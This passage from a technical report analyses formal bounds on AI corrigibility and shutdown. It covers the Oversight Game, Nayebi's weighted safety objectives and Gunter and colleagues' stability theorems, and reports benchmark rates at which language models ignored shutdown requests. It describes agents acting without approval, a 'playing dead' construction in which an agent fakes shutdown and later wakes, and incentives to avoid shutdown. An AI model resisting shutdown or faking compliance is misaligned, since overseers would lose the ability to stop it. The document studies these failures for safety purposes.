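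These conditions are exact, but we can derive an approximate version, again as an exercise. Let $v$ be the probability that a shutdown is needed and the human doesn't request it, and let $o$ be the probability that the human requests one and the agent doesn't shut down. The probability that a shutdown is needed but doesn't happen is then at most $v + o$. If only missed shutdowns cause harm, and the harm never exceeds $M$, expected harm is at most $(v+o)M$. With $v = 0.02$, $o = 0.01$ and $M = 50$, the bound is 1.5.

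This bound needs no assumptions about the agent's objective or beliefs. However, $v$ and $o$ describe failures of behaviour, and a small implementation error can make either of them large. Suppose the agent in the running example hears the human's answer and then decides whether to follow it. If its believed probability of the bad case falls from just above 1/19 to just below, it switches from obeying every order to stop to disobeying all of them. A hard-coded override keeps $o$ small despite such errors, but only when the human has a chance to use it.

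### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove bounds under error for a multi-step setting. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a control layer around it. At each step, the layer chooses whether to let the agent act or to ask the human, while the human chooses whether to trust or to oversee. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the human chooses to oversee.

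Their main theorem concerns a switch from asking to acting in one state. Under certain conditions, if the switch doesn't reduce the AI's value, it doesn't reduce the human's value either. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both sides the same reward, and the result is then immediate. The more useful version allows each side's reward to differ from a shared one by at most $\kappa$ per step. A switch that doesn't reduce the AI's value can then cost the human at most

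$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The proof is a multi-step form of the value-loss lemma. The two sides' rewards differ by at most $2\kappa$ per step, so their values differ by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and this difference enters once for asking and once for acting. Nothing in the argument requires that only one state change. The same limit therefore covers a switch in any number of states, provided that the AI's total value does not fall and the human's policy stays the same.

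If the shared reward runs from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the human can lose at most 4 per cent of the largest possible value, for any discount factor. The bound is proportional to $\kappa$ with a reasonable constant, and becomes vacuous only when $\kappa$ reaches 0.25. But $\kappa$ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, and Carey's sign error would again make the limit 208. The bound also assumes that the AI's value has not actually fallen. If the AI misjudges how the switch affects its own value, that error adds to the human's loss.

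Overman and Bayati also bound how much oversight can reduce performance on the original task. If each replacement action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 5 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If oversight shuts the agent down instead, the bound holds only when shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

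In the experiments, both sides share a reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each request or intervention. In a gridworld with lava, the penalties are 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for a request and an intervention. If we ignore later steps, asking is worthwhile when the probability of an unsafe action is above 0.4 per cent, and an error in that probability lowers expected reward by at most 50 times the size of the error. This is the off-switch calculation with different numbers. The layer learned to ask near the lava, and violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero.

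A second experiment used 144 tasks in which AI assistants operate tools such as email and smart locks, often with incomplete instructions. Separately trained copies of a language model played the AI and its human overseer. In risky situations the AI asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the overseer intervened 99.8 per cent of the time, so one or both failed in at most 0.8 per cent of cases. In safe situations both rates were below 4 per cent. The overseer had trained on the same reward and the same kind of task as the AI, so its 0.2 per cent failure rate is not an estimate of $v$ for a human supervisor.

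## Ranking safety objectives above the task: a published failure bound

In the off-switch game, an agent asks for approval only if it expects the human's answer to be useful, so a wrong belief can stop it from asking. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, removes this dependence by weighting a reward for asking so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Nayebi says in a post summarising the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, that the framework gives explicit bounds on the probability of failure when the agent learns and plans imperfectly. For a single decision, the bound is proportionate, though one part of the proof needs repair. For a series of decisions, its conditions are too strict for any ordinary agent to meet.

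### Five objectives and their weights

The setting is Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, in which each side has private information. Besides its usual three moves (acting, waiting and switching itself off), the agent can send a message. Its utility combines five scores, and the weights below are for this section's running example.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 4 |
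| Switch access | minus the expected change in whether the off switch works | 3 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement in the message is true, −1 otherwise | 2 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, as in AUP, from 0 to −1 | 1 |
| Task | the ordinary task utility, between $-B$ and $B$ | 0.1 |

The agent maximizes the weighted sum of its safety and task scores. Nayebi calls this sum lexicographic because the weights are far enough apart for the safety objectives to take priority over the task. A strict ranking without weights would be fragile, since an error of 0.001 in the first score could override any difference in the others.

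Nayebi motivates the separate scores with a proof that no single reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' desiderata. If an agent can rewire itself to receive a much larger reward, it will. But a weighted sum is also a single reward, and the same argument applies to it. Nayebi's agent avoids the problem because the game does not include a rewiring action. (The workshop version that Nayebi published in 2026 adds an auxiliary goal that penalises changes to the agent's objectives, but a large enough reward for rewiring would outweigh that too.)

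The deference score rewards the agent for asking, regardless of what it believes about the action or how often the human makes mistakes, but not for obeying the answer. The rules of the game enforce a refusal by turning the agent off. A real system would need something like the hard-coded override in Carey's games to enforce it.

Always asking need not reduce the payoff much if the agent can explain itself. In the file-deletion example from the previous section, always asking averaged 1 and the best plan averaged 7/4. If the agent can also tell the user whether the code is legacy or modern, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average for always asking to 2.

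### The single-step theorem

Let $e$ be the model error, the largest difference between the learned and the true weighted sum over all possible histories of the game, and let $g$ be the planning error. A failure means that the agent acts or switches itself off without approval, makes a false statement, or has a nonzero impact penalty. Nayebi's theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; C\,(g + 4e), \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}.$$

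The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ come from three comparisons. The weights are $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, and $c$ is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty.

1. If the agent waits instead of acting, its deference score rises by 2. At worst, it loses 2 on truthfulness, 1 on impact and $2B$ on the task, so it gains at least $\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$.
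2. If it replaces a false statement with a true one, it gains at least $\Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$.
3. If it replaces a message that has an impact with one that has none, it gains at least $\Delta_3 = c\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$.

Each comparison supports a margin argument of the same kind as the margin lemma, and Nayebi adds the three resulting limits.

Suppose $B$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.5 (Nayebi's $c_{\min}$ is then −0.5). With the weights in the table, the margins are 2.8, 2.8 and 0.3, and $C$ is about 4.05. If the model and planning errors are both 0.01, the probability of failure is at most $4.05 \times 0.05$, or about 20 per cent. Most of that bound comes from the third margin. The probability that the agent acts or switches itself off without approval is at most 1.8 per cent.

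The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. Nayebi defines planning error by the true utility, so planning error already includes any loss from a wrong objective, and the model error could be left out. If $g$ instead measures the shortfall in the agent's own objective, as elsewhere in this report, the value-loss lemma replaces the 4 with a 2. Every failure is at least 0.3 worse than waiting with a true message that has no impact, so if that choice is always available, the margin lemma lowers the limit further, to $0.03/0.3$, or 10 per cent.

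### How accurate the scores must be

Multiplying every weight by ten lowers $C$ to about 0.4, but the model and planning errors grow tenfold too, so the limit is 20 per cent again.

The weights also magnify errors in the individual scores. They add up to 10.1, so an error of up to 0.001 in each score can produce a model error of about 0.01. An error of up to 0.01 in each score can produce a model error of about 0.1, which raises the limit to about 168 per cent and makes it vacuous.

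Changing the ratios between the weights can lower the limit, but it can also make the agent worse at its task. If the designers reduce the task weight from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit falls from 20 to about 14 per cent for the same model and planning errors. By the value-loss lemma, those errors cause the agent to lose at most 0.03 of total utility, and in the worst case all of that loss comes from the task. Dividing by the task weight gives a possible loss of 0.3 units of task utility at the original weight and 3 at the lower one. The range of task utility is only 2, so at the lower weight the agent might do nothing useful.

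In the abstract, Nayebi describes the scores as learned to a small mean-squared error, and the November 2025 revision keeps that wording. The theorems need a small worst-case error, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose the learned deference score is wrong by 2 in one history out of a million and exact in the rest. The mean-squared error is 0.000004, but deference has a weight of 4, so the model error is 8 and the bound is useless. If the agent can bring about that history, it may have a reason to do so.

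The July 2025 version of the paper suggests signals that developers could use with current language models, such as the probability the model assigns to a stop token (for deference) and factual-accuracy tests (for truthfulness). Developers can measure the average error of such signals, but not the worst-case error over all histories. Nayebi later described the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not a turnkey solution for current language models.

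### Very small impacts

The third margin depends on the smallest nonzero impact penalty, which may be tiny because the penalty is an average over auxiliary goals. If there are ten goals and a message changes the expected value of just one by 0.01, the penalty is 0.001. In the example, the third margin would then be less than 0.001 even with a negligible task weight, and $C$ would exceed 1,000.

Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, every nonzero penalty counts as at least 0.5, which restores the original margin. But rounding also magnifies estimation errors. If the agent estimates a penalty of 0.001 where the true penalty is zero, the rounded score is wrong by 0.5, and the bound is vacuous again. A simpler fix would be to leave the score unrounded and count only penalties of 0.5 or more as failures. The original proof then gives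 the same margin, though the bound no longer limits smaller impacts.

Nayebi's proof also assumes that the agent always has a message with no impact. This is doubtful when the approved action does something useful, such as deleting files, because useful actions usually change what someone can achieve. If a refusal leaves the auxiliary goals unchanged, the agent prefers a refusal to any approved action with measurable impact, because low impact outranks the task. It would then choose true statements that make the human likely to refuse and shut it down, which would violate the desideratum that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown.

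### Statements that the agent cannot verify

The truthfulness part of the proof has a gap. Nayebi counts a statement as true or false according to the actual state of the world, which the agent can't fully observe. The proof replaces every false statement with a true one, but an agent that doesn't know which of its statements are false can't make that replacement. (This and the later corrections to the theorems are elementary checks made for this report, not published results.)

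Suppose a program is equally likely to work or fail, and the agent has a test that is right 99 per cent of the time. Running the program is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and a refusal is worth 0. The user approves only if the agent states that the program works. Neither choice affects the auxiliary goals, and the program has just passed the test.

| | Says that the program works | Says nothing |
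|---|---|---|
| Deference | 4 | 4 |
| Truthfulness, on average | 1.96 | 2 |
| Task, on average | 0.098 | 0 |
| Total | 6.058 | 6 |

The agent makes the statement, which is false one time in a hundred. The agent's objective is exact and its planning is perfect, so the theorem gives a failure probability of zero.

One repair is to score a statement by whether the agent's observations establish it. The agent would then have to say that the program passed the test, which is certainly true. Another is to keep Nayebi's score and accept a weaker limit. If the agent can always wait with a true message that has no impact, the probability of a false statement is at most

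$$\frac{2B\alpha_5 + 2e + g}{2\alpha_3}.$$

In the example this is about 5.8 per cent, and 5 per cent would remain even if both errors were zero. The low-impact part of the proof has a similar problem when the impact depends on facts the agent can't observe.

The limit on acting without approval does not have this gap, because the agent always knows whether it is waiting. With the first repair, and if the agent can predict the impacts, the whole single-step result is a proportionate bound. Its constant is reasonable as long as the smallest margin is not too small and developers can learn the scores with a small worst-case error.

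### Many rounds and the discount factor

Nayebi extends the theorem to a game of $T$ rounds with a discount factor $\gamma$. The agent can now create subagents, and Nayebi assumes that they inherit all five objectives unchanged. The limit on the probability of any failure becomes

$$\left(g + \frac{4e}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j - \varepsilon_0}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_0 = \frac{2W\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

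where $W$ is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by $B$. The term $\varepsilon_0$ allows for the possibility that correcting one mistake makes every later round as bad as possible. The theorem requires each margin to be larger than $\varepsilon_0$.

This is possible only for a very small discount factor, below 1/11. The third margin is less than $\alpha_4$, because $c$ is at most 1, so the condition requires $\alpha_4 > \varepsilon_0$. The weights $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are at least $\alpha_4$, so they also exceed $\varepsilon_0$. The first margin then requires $\alpha_1 > 2\varepsilon_0$, and so $W > 5\varepsilon_0$. This means that $1 > 10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the limit of 1/11. With the example's weights, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.015.

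In the July 2025 proof, Nayebi derives a limit of 1/3 when $c$ is 1 by raising one weight at a time and comparing the growth of its margin with the growth of $\varepsilon_0$. But the weights must stay in order, so raising $\alpha_4$ eventually requires raising the three above it, which increases $\varepsilon_0$ further. At a discount factor of 1/11, the next round counts for 9 per cent as much as the current one, and the round after that for less than 1 per cent. Designers who want an agent to plan ahead usually choose factors such as 0.99.

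For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests reward clipping, which caps the size of each round's reward. Clipping can't raise the limit on the discount factor above 1/2. If no reward is larger than $b$ in size, no margin can exceed $2b$, while $\varepsilon_0$ becomes $2b\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2b$ whenever $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more.

Some condition on the discount factor is necessary, because a patient agent may accept one penalty now for a long series of later gains. In the example, the penalties for acting without approval are at most 8 for deference, 3 for switch access and 1 for impact. If doing so raises task utility by 1.5 in every later round, those gains total about 15 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent acts without approval even if its objective is exact.

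The risk of shutdown gives the agent a second reason to avoid asking. Nayebi's deference score is zero when the agent makes none of the three moves. If this applies after a shutdown, the agent loses 4 in every later round, or 396 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. A 5 per cent chance of shutdown is then an expected loss of about 20, which is more than the agent loses by acting without approval. Designers could keep awarding the safety scores after a shutdown, which is a form of the compensation used in utility indifference.

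### The factor for the number of rounds

The last factor in the bound is a sum of inverse powers of the discount factor, so it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A discounted objective gives late rounds little weight, so a late failure reduces it only slightly. The table uses the example's weights and a discount factor of 0.01, which meets the margin condition. Total error here means $g + 4e/(1-\gamma)$.

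| Rounds | Last factor | Largest total error for a 20 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 101 | 0.00018 |
| 3 | 10,101 | 0.0000018 |
| 10 | about $10^{18}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ |

The margin condition rules out a discount factor of 0.99, at which the last factor would be only about 171 for 100 rounds.

The proof also contains a smaller slip. Nayebi subtracts the full $\varepsilon_0$ for the effect on later rounds, then treats that term as if it had been multiplied by the probability of a mistake. Correcting the subtraction gives the stated result, because later rounds change only when the agent has made a mistake that the proof replaces.

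A different comparison gives a more useful bound. Suppose that designers keep paying the safety scores after a shutdown, that the agent can predict whether a choice will be a failure, and that it can always wait with a true message that has no impact. An agent that does so gets the highest safety scores in every round, so a violation can bring it nothing except later task utility. The margin is then

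$$m = c\,\alpha_4 - \frac{2B\alpha_5}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a task weight of 0.001, $m$ is 0.3. If the agent's plan from each round onward falls short of the best plan by at most $g$, and the model error is $e$, the probability of failure in any one round is at most $\big(g + 2e/(1-\gamma)\big)/m$, and the total grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. For $g = 0.001$ and $e = 0.00001$, the limit is 1 per cent per round. To get the model error that low, developers would have to learn each score to within about one part in a million.

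### Loss of control and benefit to people

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control, using a meter that runs from 0 for full human control to 1 for none. If no failure occurs, the theorem limits the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds to $\exp(-\lambda^2/2T)$. For $\lambda = 1/2$ and $T = 10$, this limit is 98.8 per cent. The bound is correct but gives almost no information, and it becomes weaker with every round.

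Corrigibility alone does not ensure that people benefit on average, as Nayebi shows with a human who approves every action, including harmful ones. For a single decision, let $u$ be the average task utility when no failure occurs, and let $B$ be the largest loss a failure can cause. People benefit on average if the probability of failure is at most $u/(B+u)$. If that probability is 20 per cent and $B = 1$, a $u$ of about 0.25 is enough.

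For many rounds, Nayebi compares the result with the utility of shutting down immediately, and lets $u$ be the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure. The theorem then guarantees a net benefit for a positive error only if $u$ is greater than $B$. But $B$ is defined as the largest possible task utility, so $u$ can at most equal it, and when they are equal the permitted error is zero. Nayebi describes the condition as non-vacuous when $u$ is at least $B$. Both the July 2025 version and the 2026 workshop version contain this condition.

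The difficulty arises because the proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as the best possible result on the task. If shutdown is always worth zero, people benefit on average whenever the probability of any failure is at most $u/(B+u)$, as in the single-step case. The condition is then meaningful again, but applying it still requires a usable bound on the probability of failure over many rounds.

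In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi said that people can use the framework to quantify failure probabilities, and that whether these are acceptable depends on the deployment. The corrected theorem does make it possible to quantify the failure probability for one decision, given a limit on the worst-case error.

### Agents that someone has modified

The bounds assume that the agent still has its five objectives. If an attacker may have replaced them, people might want a general test of whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no test works for all agents and environments. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that runs the program and commits a violation if and only if the program finishes. A general test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

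People can still prove that a particular agent is safe, or test an agent for a limited number of steps. Nayebi proposes a statistical test for the second case and claims that it efficiently determines whether the probability of a violation is zero. But in the July 2025 proof, an agent passes if its estimated violation rate is below one in four, so an agent that violates corrigibility in a tenth of its runs would probably pass. Sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. By the usual statistical rule, 3,000 runs without a violation limit the rate to about one in a thousand, and only for the kinds of situation the testers sampled.

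## Whether shutdown behaviour survives a change of environment

An agent that always shuts down in tests may fail to do so when its environment changes, and the error is then the difference between the two environments. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two theorems about such changes, one for agents that nearly maximize a known reward and one for agents with a fixed policy, such as language models.

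### Safe states and the distance between environments

Gunter and colleagues model an environment as a Markov decision process with a set of safe states, which the agent can't leave. The simplest example is a single state in which the agent is off. Designers can also use a stricter definition, such as counting only shutdowns that leave no subagents running.

The bisimulation distance compares two states by their rewards and by where each action leads. For a state $s$ in one environment and $s'$ in another, it is

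$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\big|R(s,a)-R'(s',a)\big| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(s,a),P'(s',a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$R$ and $R'$ are the rewards, $P$ and $P'$ give the probabilities of the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The paper also allows other weights. Turning one probability distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and the Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance $d$ it moves. The definition of $d$ is recursive, but applying it repeatedly, starting from zero, converges to a single answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does $d$.

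The distance between two environments is the largest distance between a state in either one and its closest counterpart in the other. The environments can have different numbers of states. For example, if one room in a simulation becomes two rooms with the same rewards and exits, the distance is zero.

### The theorem for near-optimal agents

Suppose that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, from every starting state, reaches a safe state in at most $N$ expected steps. The first theorem then gives a positive $\delta$, which depends on the original environment. If a new environment is at a distance below $\delta$ from the original, and its safe states are all more than $\sqrt\delta$ from every other state, then every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal in the new environment reaches a safe state in at most $N+1$ expected steps.

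The tolerance shrinks because values shift slightly between the environments. A policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal in the new environment is still within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the old one if $\delta$ is small enough. Because the states are separated, a small distance implies a small change in probabilities. If each unit of probability moved adds at least $\sqrt\delta$ to the distance, and the total distance is about $\delta$, at most about $\sqrt\delta$ of probability can have moved. Small changes in probability have a small effect on the expected time to shutdown, so the extra step could be any positive amount, though a smaller amount requires a smaller $\delta$.

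The theorem gives no formula for $\delta$, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. For example, an agent that shuts down with probability $1/N$ at each step has an expected time to shutdown of $N$ steps. That time stays below $N+1$ only if the probability falls by less than $1/(N(N+1))$. For $N = 10$ this is about 0.009, so by the proof's estimate $\delta$ must be about 0.00008. For $N = 1{,}000$, $\delta$ must be about $10^{-12}$.

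### Playing dead

The separation condition excludes states that closely resemble shutdown but let the agent escape. Gunter and colleagues show that without this condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can result in near-optimal agents that never shut down. They add a "playing dead" state with almost the same rewards as shutdown and a small chance of escape, then make every transition that used to lead to shutdown lead there instead. They compare this to digital organisms that played dead in experiments on simulated evolution.

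In this construction no agent could shut down, because no route to the real shutdown state remains. A variant worked out here gives the agent a choice:

1. A robot has two buttons. Either one finishes a job, for a reward of 1, and then switches the robot off permanently, with no further reward. Every policy therefore shuts down after one step.
2. In the new environment, the second button leads to a fake off state. The robot earns nothing there, but at each step it can try to wake up. It succeeds with a probability of 0.001 and can then do the job again.
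3. At a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of doing the job again makes the fake state worth about 0.009. The second button is therefore worth about 1.008, compared with 1 for the first.
4. An optimal robot always presses the second button. It wakes after about 1,000 steps on average, does the job, and presses the second button again, so it never shuts down.

The fake state is about 0.0009 from the real off state, and the two environments are also about 0.0009 apart. If the chance of waking is one in a million, the distance and the gain from the second button both become a thousand times smaller, but the optimal robot still never shuts down. The theorem doesn't apply because, for environments 0.0009 apart, it requires the real off state to be at least 0.03 from every other state.

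The distance is small because of discounting. A discounted bisimulation distance is smaller the later a difference between two systems appears, as *Quantifying Masking Fault-Tolerance via Fair Stochastic Games* (2023) notes. Without discounting, the distance is at its maximum whenever the systems are certain to differ eventually. Removing the discount would therefore expose the fake state, but it would also assign the maximum distance to many harmless changes.

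Separation alone is not enough either, because the distance does not depend on which states are safe. Suppose someone disconnects the off switch, so that the agent ends in a state with the same rewards and transitions as before but keeps running. The distance is zero, and if the new environment has no safe states, the separation condition holds trivially. The theorem therefore also requires each old safe state to have a safe counterpart within $\delta$. Any new state within $\delta$ of the old shutdown state is then within $2\delta$ of a safe one, so for $\delta$ below 1/4 it must also be safe by the separation condition.

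### An explicit bound when the states correspond

We can calculate the tolerance when the two environments have the same states, safe states and rewards, and differ only in their transition probabilities. This is another exercise, not a published theorem. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and each action's transition probabilities differ by at most $x$ in total variation. By the standard result used earlier, any policy's value changes by at most $v = \gamma x/(1-\gamma)^2$. A policy within $\varepsilon - 2v$ of optimal in the new environment is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the old one, where it shuts down in at most $N$ expected steps.

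Let $T$ be its longest expected time to shutdown in the new environment, over all starting states. Each of the $N$ expected steps can go differently with a probability of at most $x$, and each such change adds at most $T$ steps. Hence $T \le N + NxT$, and if $Nx$ is below 1,

$$T \;\le\; \frac{N}{1-Nx}.$$

For $N = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $x = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every policy within 0.32 of optimal shuts down in at most 10.1 expected steps. For small changes, the delay is about $N^2x$ steps. If $N$ is 500, the limit doubles from 500 to 1,000 steps, and if $N$ is 1,000, the bound gives no limit.

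This version needs no separation condition, because redirecting a button from the real off state to a fake one changes a transition probability by 1, the largest possible change. But someone must know that the two states are different, and they can't learn this from the bisimulation distance.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove explicit bounds for environments whose states need not match, but they don't discuss shutdown. Their main bound limits the reward lost when a policy moves from one environment to another. In the example above, it limits the loss of an optimal policy from the old environment to 1.8 in the new one, where the largest possible value is 10. The value-loss lemma gives a limit of 0.18, because it uses the matching of states. At a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible value is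 100. The main bound is then 1,980, which is vacuous, and the lemma gives 19.8.

Tao and colleagues also give a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the distance. With 20 states, a discount factor of 0.9, and an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula gives about 600 million samples for each state and action at 95 per cent confidence. Even an exact estimate of lost reward wouldn't show whether an agent shuts down, since the robot with two buttons gives up only 0.008 by choosing the real shutdown.

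### The theorem for a fixed policy

The second theorem models a language model as a policy whose actions are the tokens (pieces of text) it can produce, and does not assume that the agent maximizes anything. Each state includes an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent its input, and may include facts about the world that the model can't observe. A slight change to the query slightly changes the embedding, which changes the model's output probabilities.

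Gunter and colleagues measure the change in environment as

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\, n\, b\, \ell + t,$$

where $n$ is the number of states, $\ell$ the total distance that the embeddings move, and $t$ the sum of all the changes in the environment's own transition probabilities. The number $b$ limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For a sufficiently small change, the probability of eventually reaching a safe state falls by less than

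$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right) k\,\Delta .$$

Here $k$ is the number of safe states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. If there is only one such state, $\lambda$ is the probability of staying in it for another step.

Suppose that at each step an agent has a probability of 0.9 of continuing to work, 0.099 of shutting down, and 0.001 of disabling its off switch. Its probability of eventually shutting down is 0.99. A reworded query moves the embedding of the working state by 0.001. If $b$ is 2, this move can lower the probability of shutdown at each step to 0.098 and raise the probability of disabling the switch to 0.002, which reduces the probability of eventual shutdown to 0.98.

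With three states, $\Delta$ is 0.003, and with $\lambda = 0.9$ the multiplier is 110, so the theorem limits the fall to 0.33. The true fall is 0.01. $\Delta$ also grows with the total number of states, regardless of how many change. With a billion states, moving one embedding by the same amount would make $\Delta$ a million, and the bound would be vacuous.

An elementary comparison removes this factor. Imagine running the agent in both environments at once, with the same random choices wherever possible. If the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $x$ in total variation, the two runs separate at each step with a probability of at most $x$. Let $N$ be the expected number of steps in the old environment before the agent either shuts down or reaches a state from which it can't. The runs separate before then with a probability of at most $Nx$, so

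$$\text{fall in the probability of shutdown} \;\le\; Nx .$$

In the example, $N$ is 10 and $x$ is 0.001, which gives exactly 0.01. The bound is proportionate, holds for changes of any size, and doesn't depend on the number of states. (The published proof has a gap, since it limits a matrix by its largest eigenvalue, which is not valid for every matrix. A similar argument that counts visits to each state supports the theorem itself.)

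Applying either bound requires a limit on how sharply the model's outputs respond to its inputs. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may be very large. They also expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable, because they will be better at telling a test from real use and will represent the two more differently. Developers can at least measure how far apart the embeddings of test and real use are.

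### Eventual shutdown is a weak requirement

Both theorems concern whether an agent eventually shuts down. An agent that resists for a day and then complies can satisfy them, as can one that does serious damage first, so they guarantee much less than shutdown instructability, the condition from *Human Control*. Gunter and colleagues point out that a small random chance of shutdown at every step would make any environment safe by their definition. If a hardware fault has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently stopping the agent at each step, then $N$ is at most a million, whatever the agent wants. Such a fault can raise the probability of eventual shutdown from 0 to 1, so the second theorem limits only how fast that probability can fall.

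Designers could use a stricter set of safe states, but they would also have to check the first theorem's conditions. In the worst case, comparing two environments with 1,000 states each takes on the order of $10^{16}$ operations for each action in each round of the calculation. If every action has only one possible result, this falls to about a million. Designers also need to know which reward the agent nearly maximizes. If training gave the agent a different objective from the intended one, the theorem applies only to the objective it has.

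### Language models in different settings

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how shutdown behaviour varies between settings, though they were not testing these theorems. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of an agent's work and noted whether the model stopped. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They tested seven models on six versions of the request, using 50 tasks or sessions from each source. In the main tests, the models could check a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The table shows how often each of four models did not comply.

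| Model | SWE-bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

A low rate in one setting was a poor predictor of the rate in another. The first three columns do not isolate the effect of the task, because the sources also used different interfaces and scoring rules. The last two are easier to compare because the tasks and request wording were the same, although the runs without a signature check tested fewer points in each recording. Fable 5 went from complete compliance to ignoring almost a quarter of the requests.

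These results don't contradict the $Nx$ bound. Each test recorded the response to one request, so $N$ is about 1, and a rise of 23 percentage points means the model's average response probabilities changed by at least 0.23. Removing the signature check was a large change by this measure, though it may look minor to a person. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable, because a model without the check can't distinguish a genuine request from a forged one. When Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one.

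Two other language models also rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Tests based on recorded work may therefore be closer to deployment, which would leave a smaller change of environment for a bound to cover.

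## Replacing strict maximization with randomized choice

In most of the designs so far, the agent takes the option with the highest score, so an error that barely changes the scores can completely change its choice. If the agent instead chooses at random, with higher-scoring options more likely, its behaviour changes gradually with the error. But it then sometimes takes poor options, including the ones people most want it to avoid.

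### The softmax bound

A softmax agent starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which gives each action a trusted probability. It multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the action's utility, then rescales so that the total is one:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,\exp(U(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,\exp(U(b)/\tau)}.$$

The agent stays close to the reference policy when the temperature $\tau$ is high, and becomes a strict maximizer as $\tau$ falls toward zero.

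Suppose that $U$ is wrong by at most $e$ on every action. The numerator then changes by a factor of at most $\exp(e/\tau)$, and so does the denominator, which is a sum of such terms. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, so the probability of any action changes by a factor of at most

$$\exp(2e/\tau).$$

With an error of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, this factor is about 2.72, so a 0.1 per cent chance of interfering with the off switch becomes at most 0.27 per cent. As long as $e$ is no more than half the temperature, an action's probability rises by at most $3.5\,e/\tau$ times its original value, which is a proportionate bound. At an error of 5 the factor is about 22,000 and the bound is vacuous. (This derivation and the other calculations in this section without a named source are exercises, not published theorems.)

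Over $T$ independent choices, the factor for a particular sequence of actions compounds to $\exp(2eT/\tau)$, which is again about 22,000 for ten choices in the example. The expected number of interferences is a sum over the choices, so it still rises by a factor of at most 2.72. Over 100 choices, the chance of at least one interference rises from 9.5 per cent to at most 24 per cent.

### Comparison with a quantilizer

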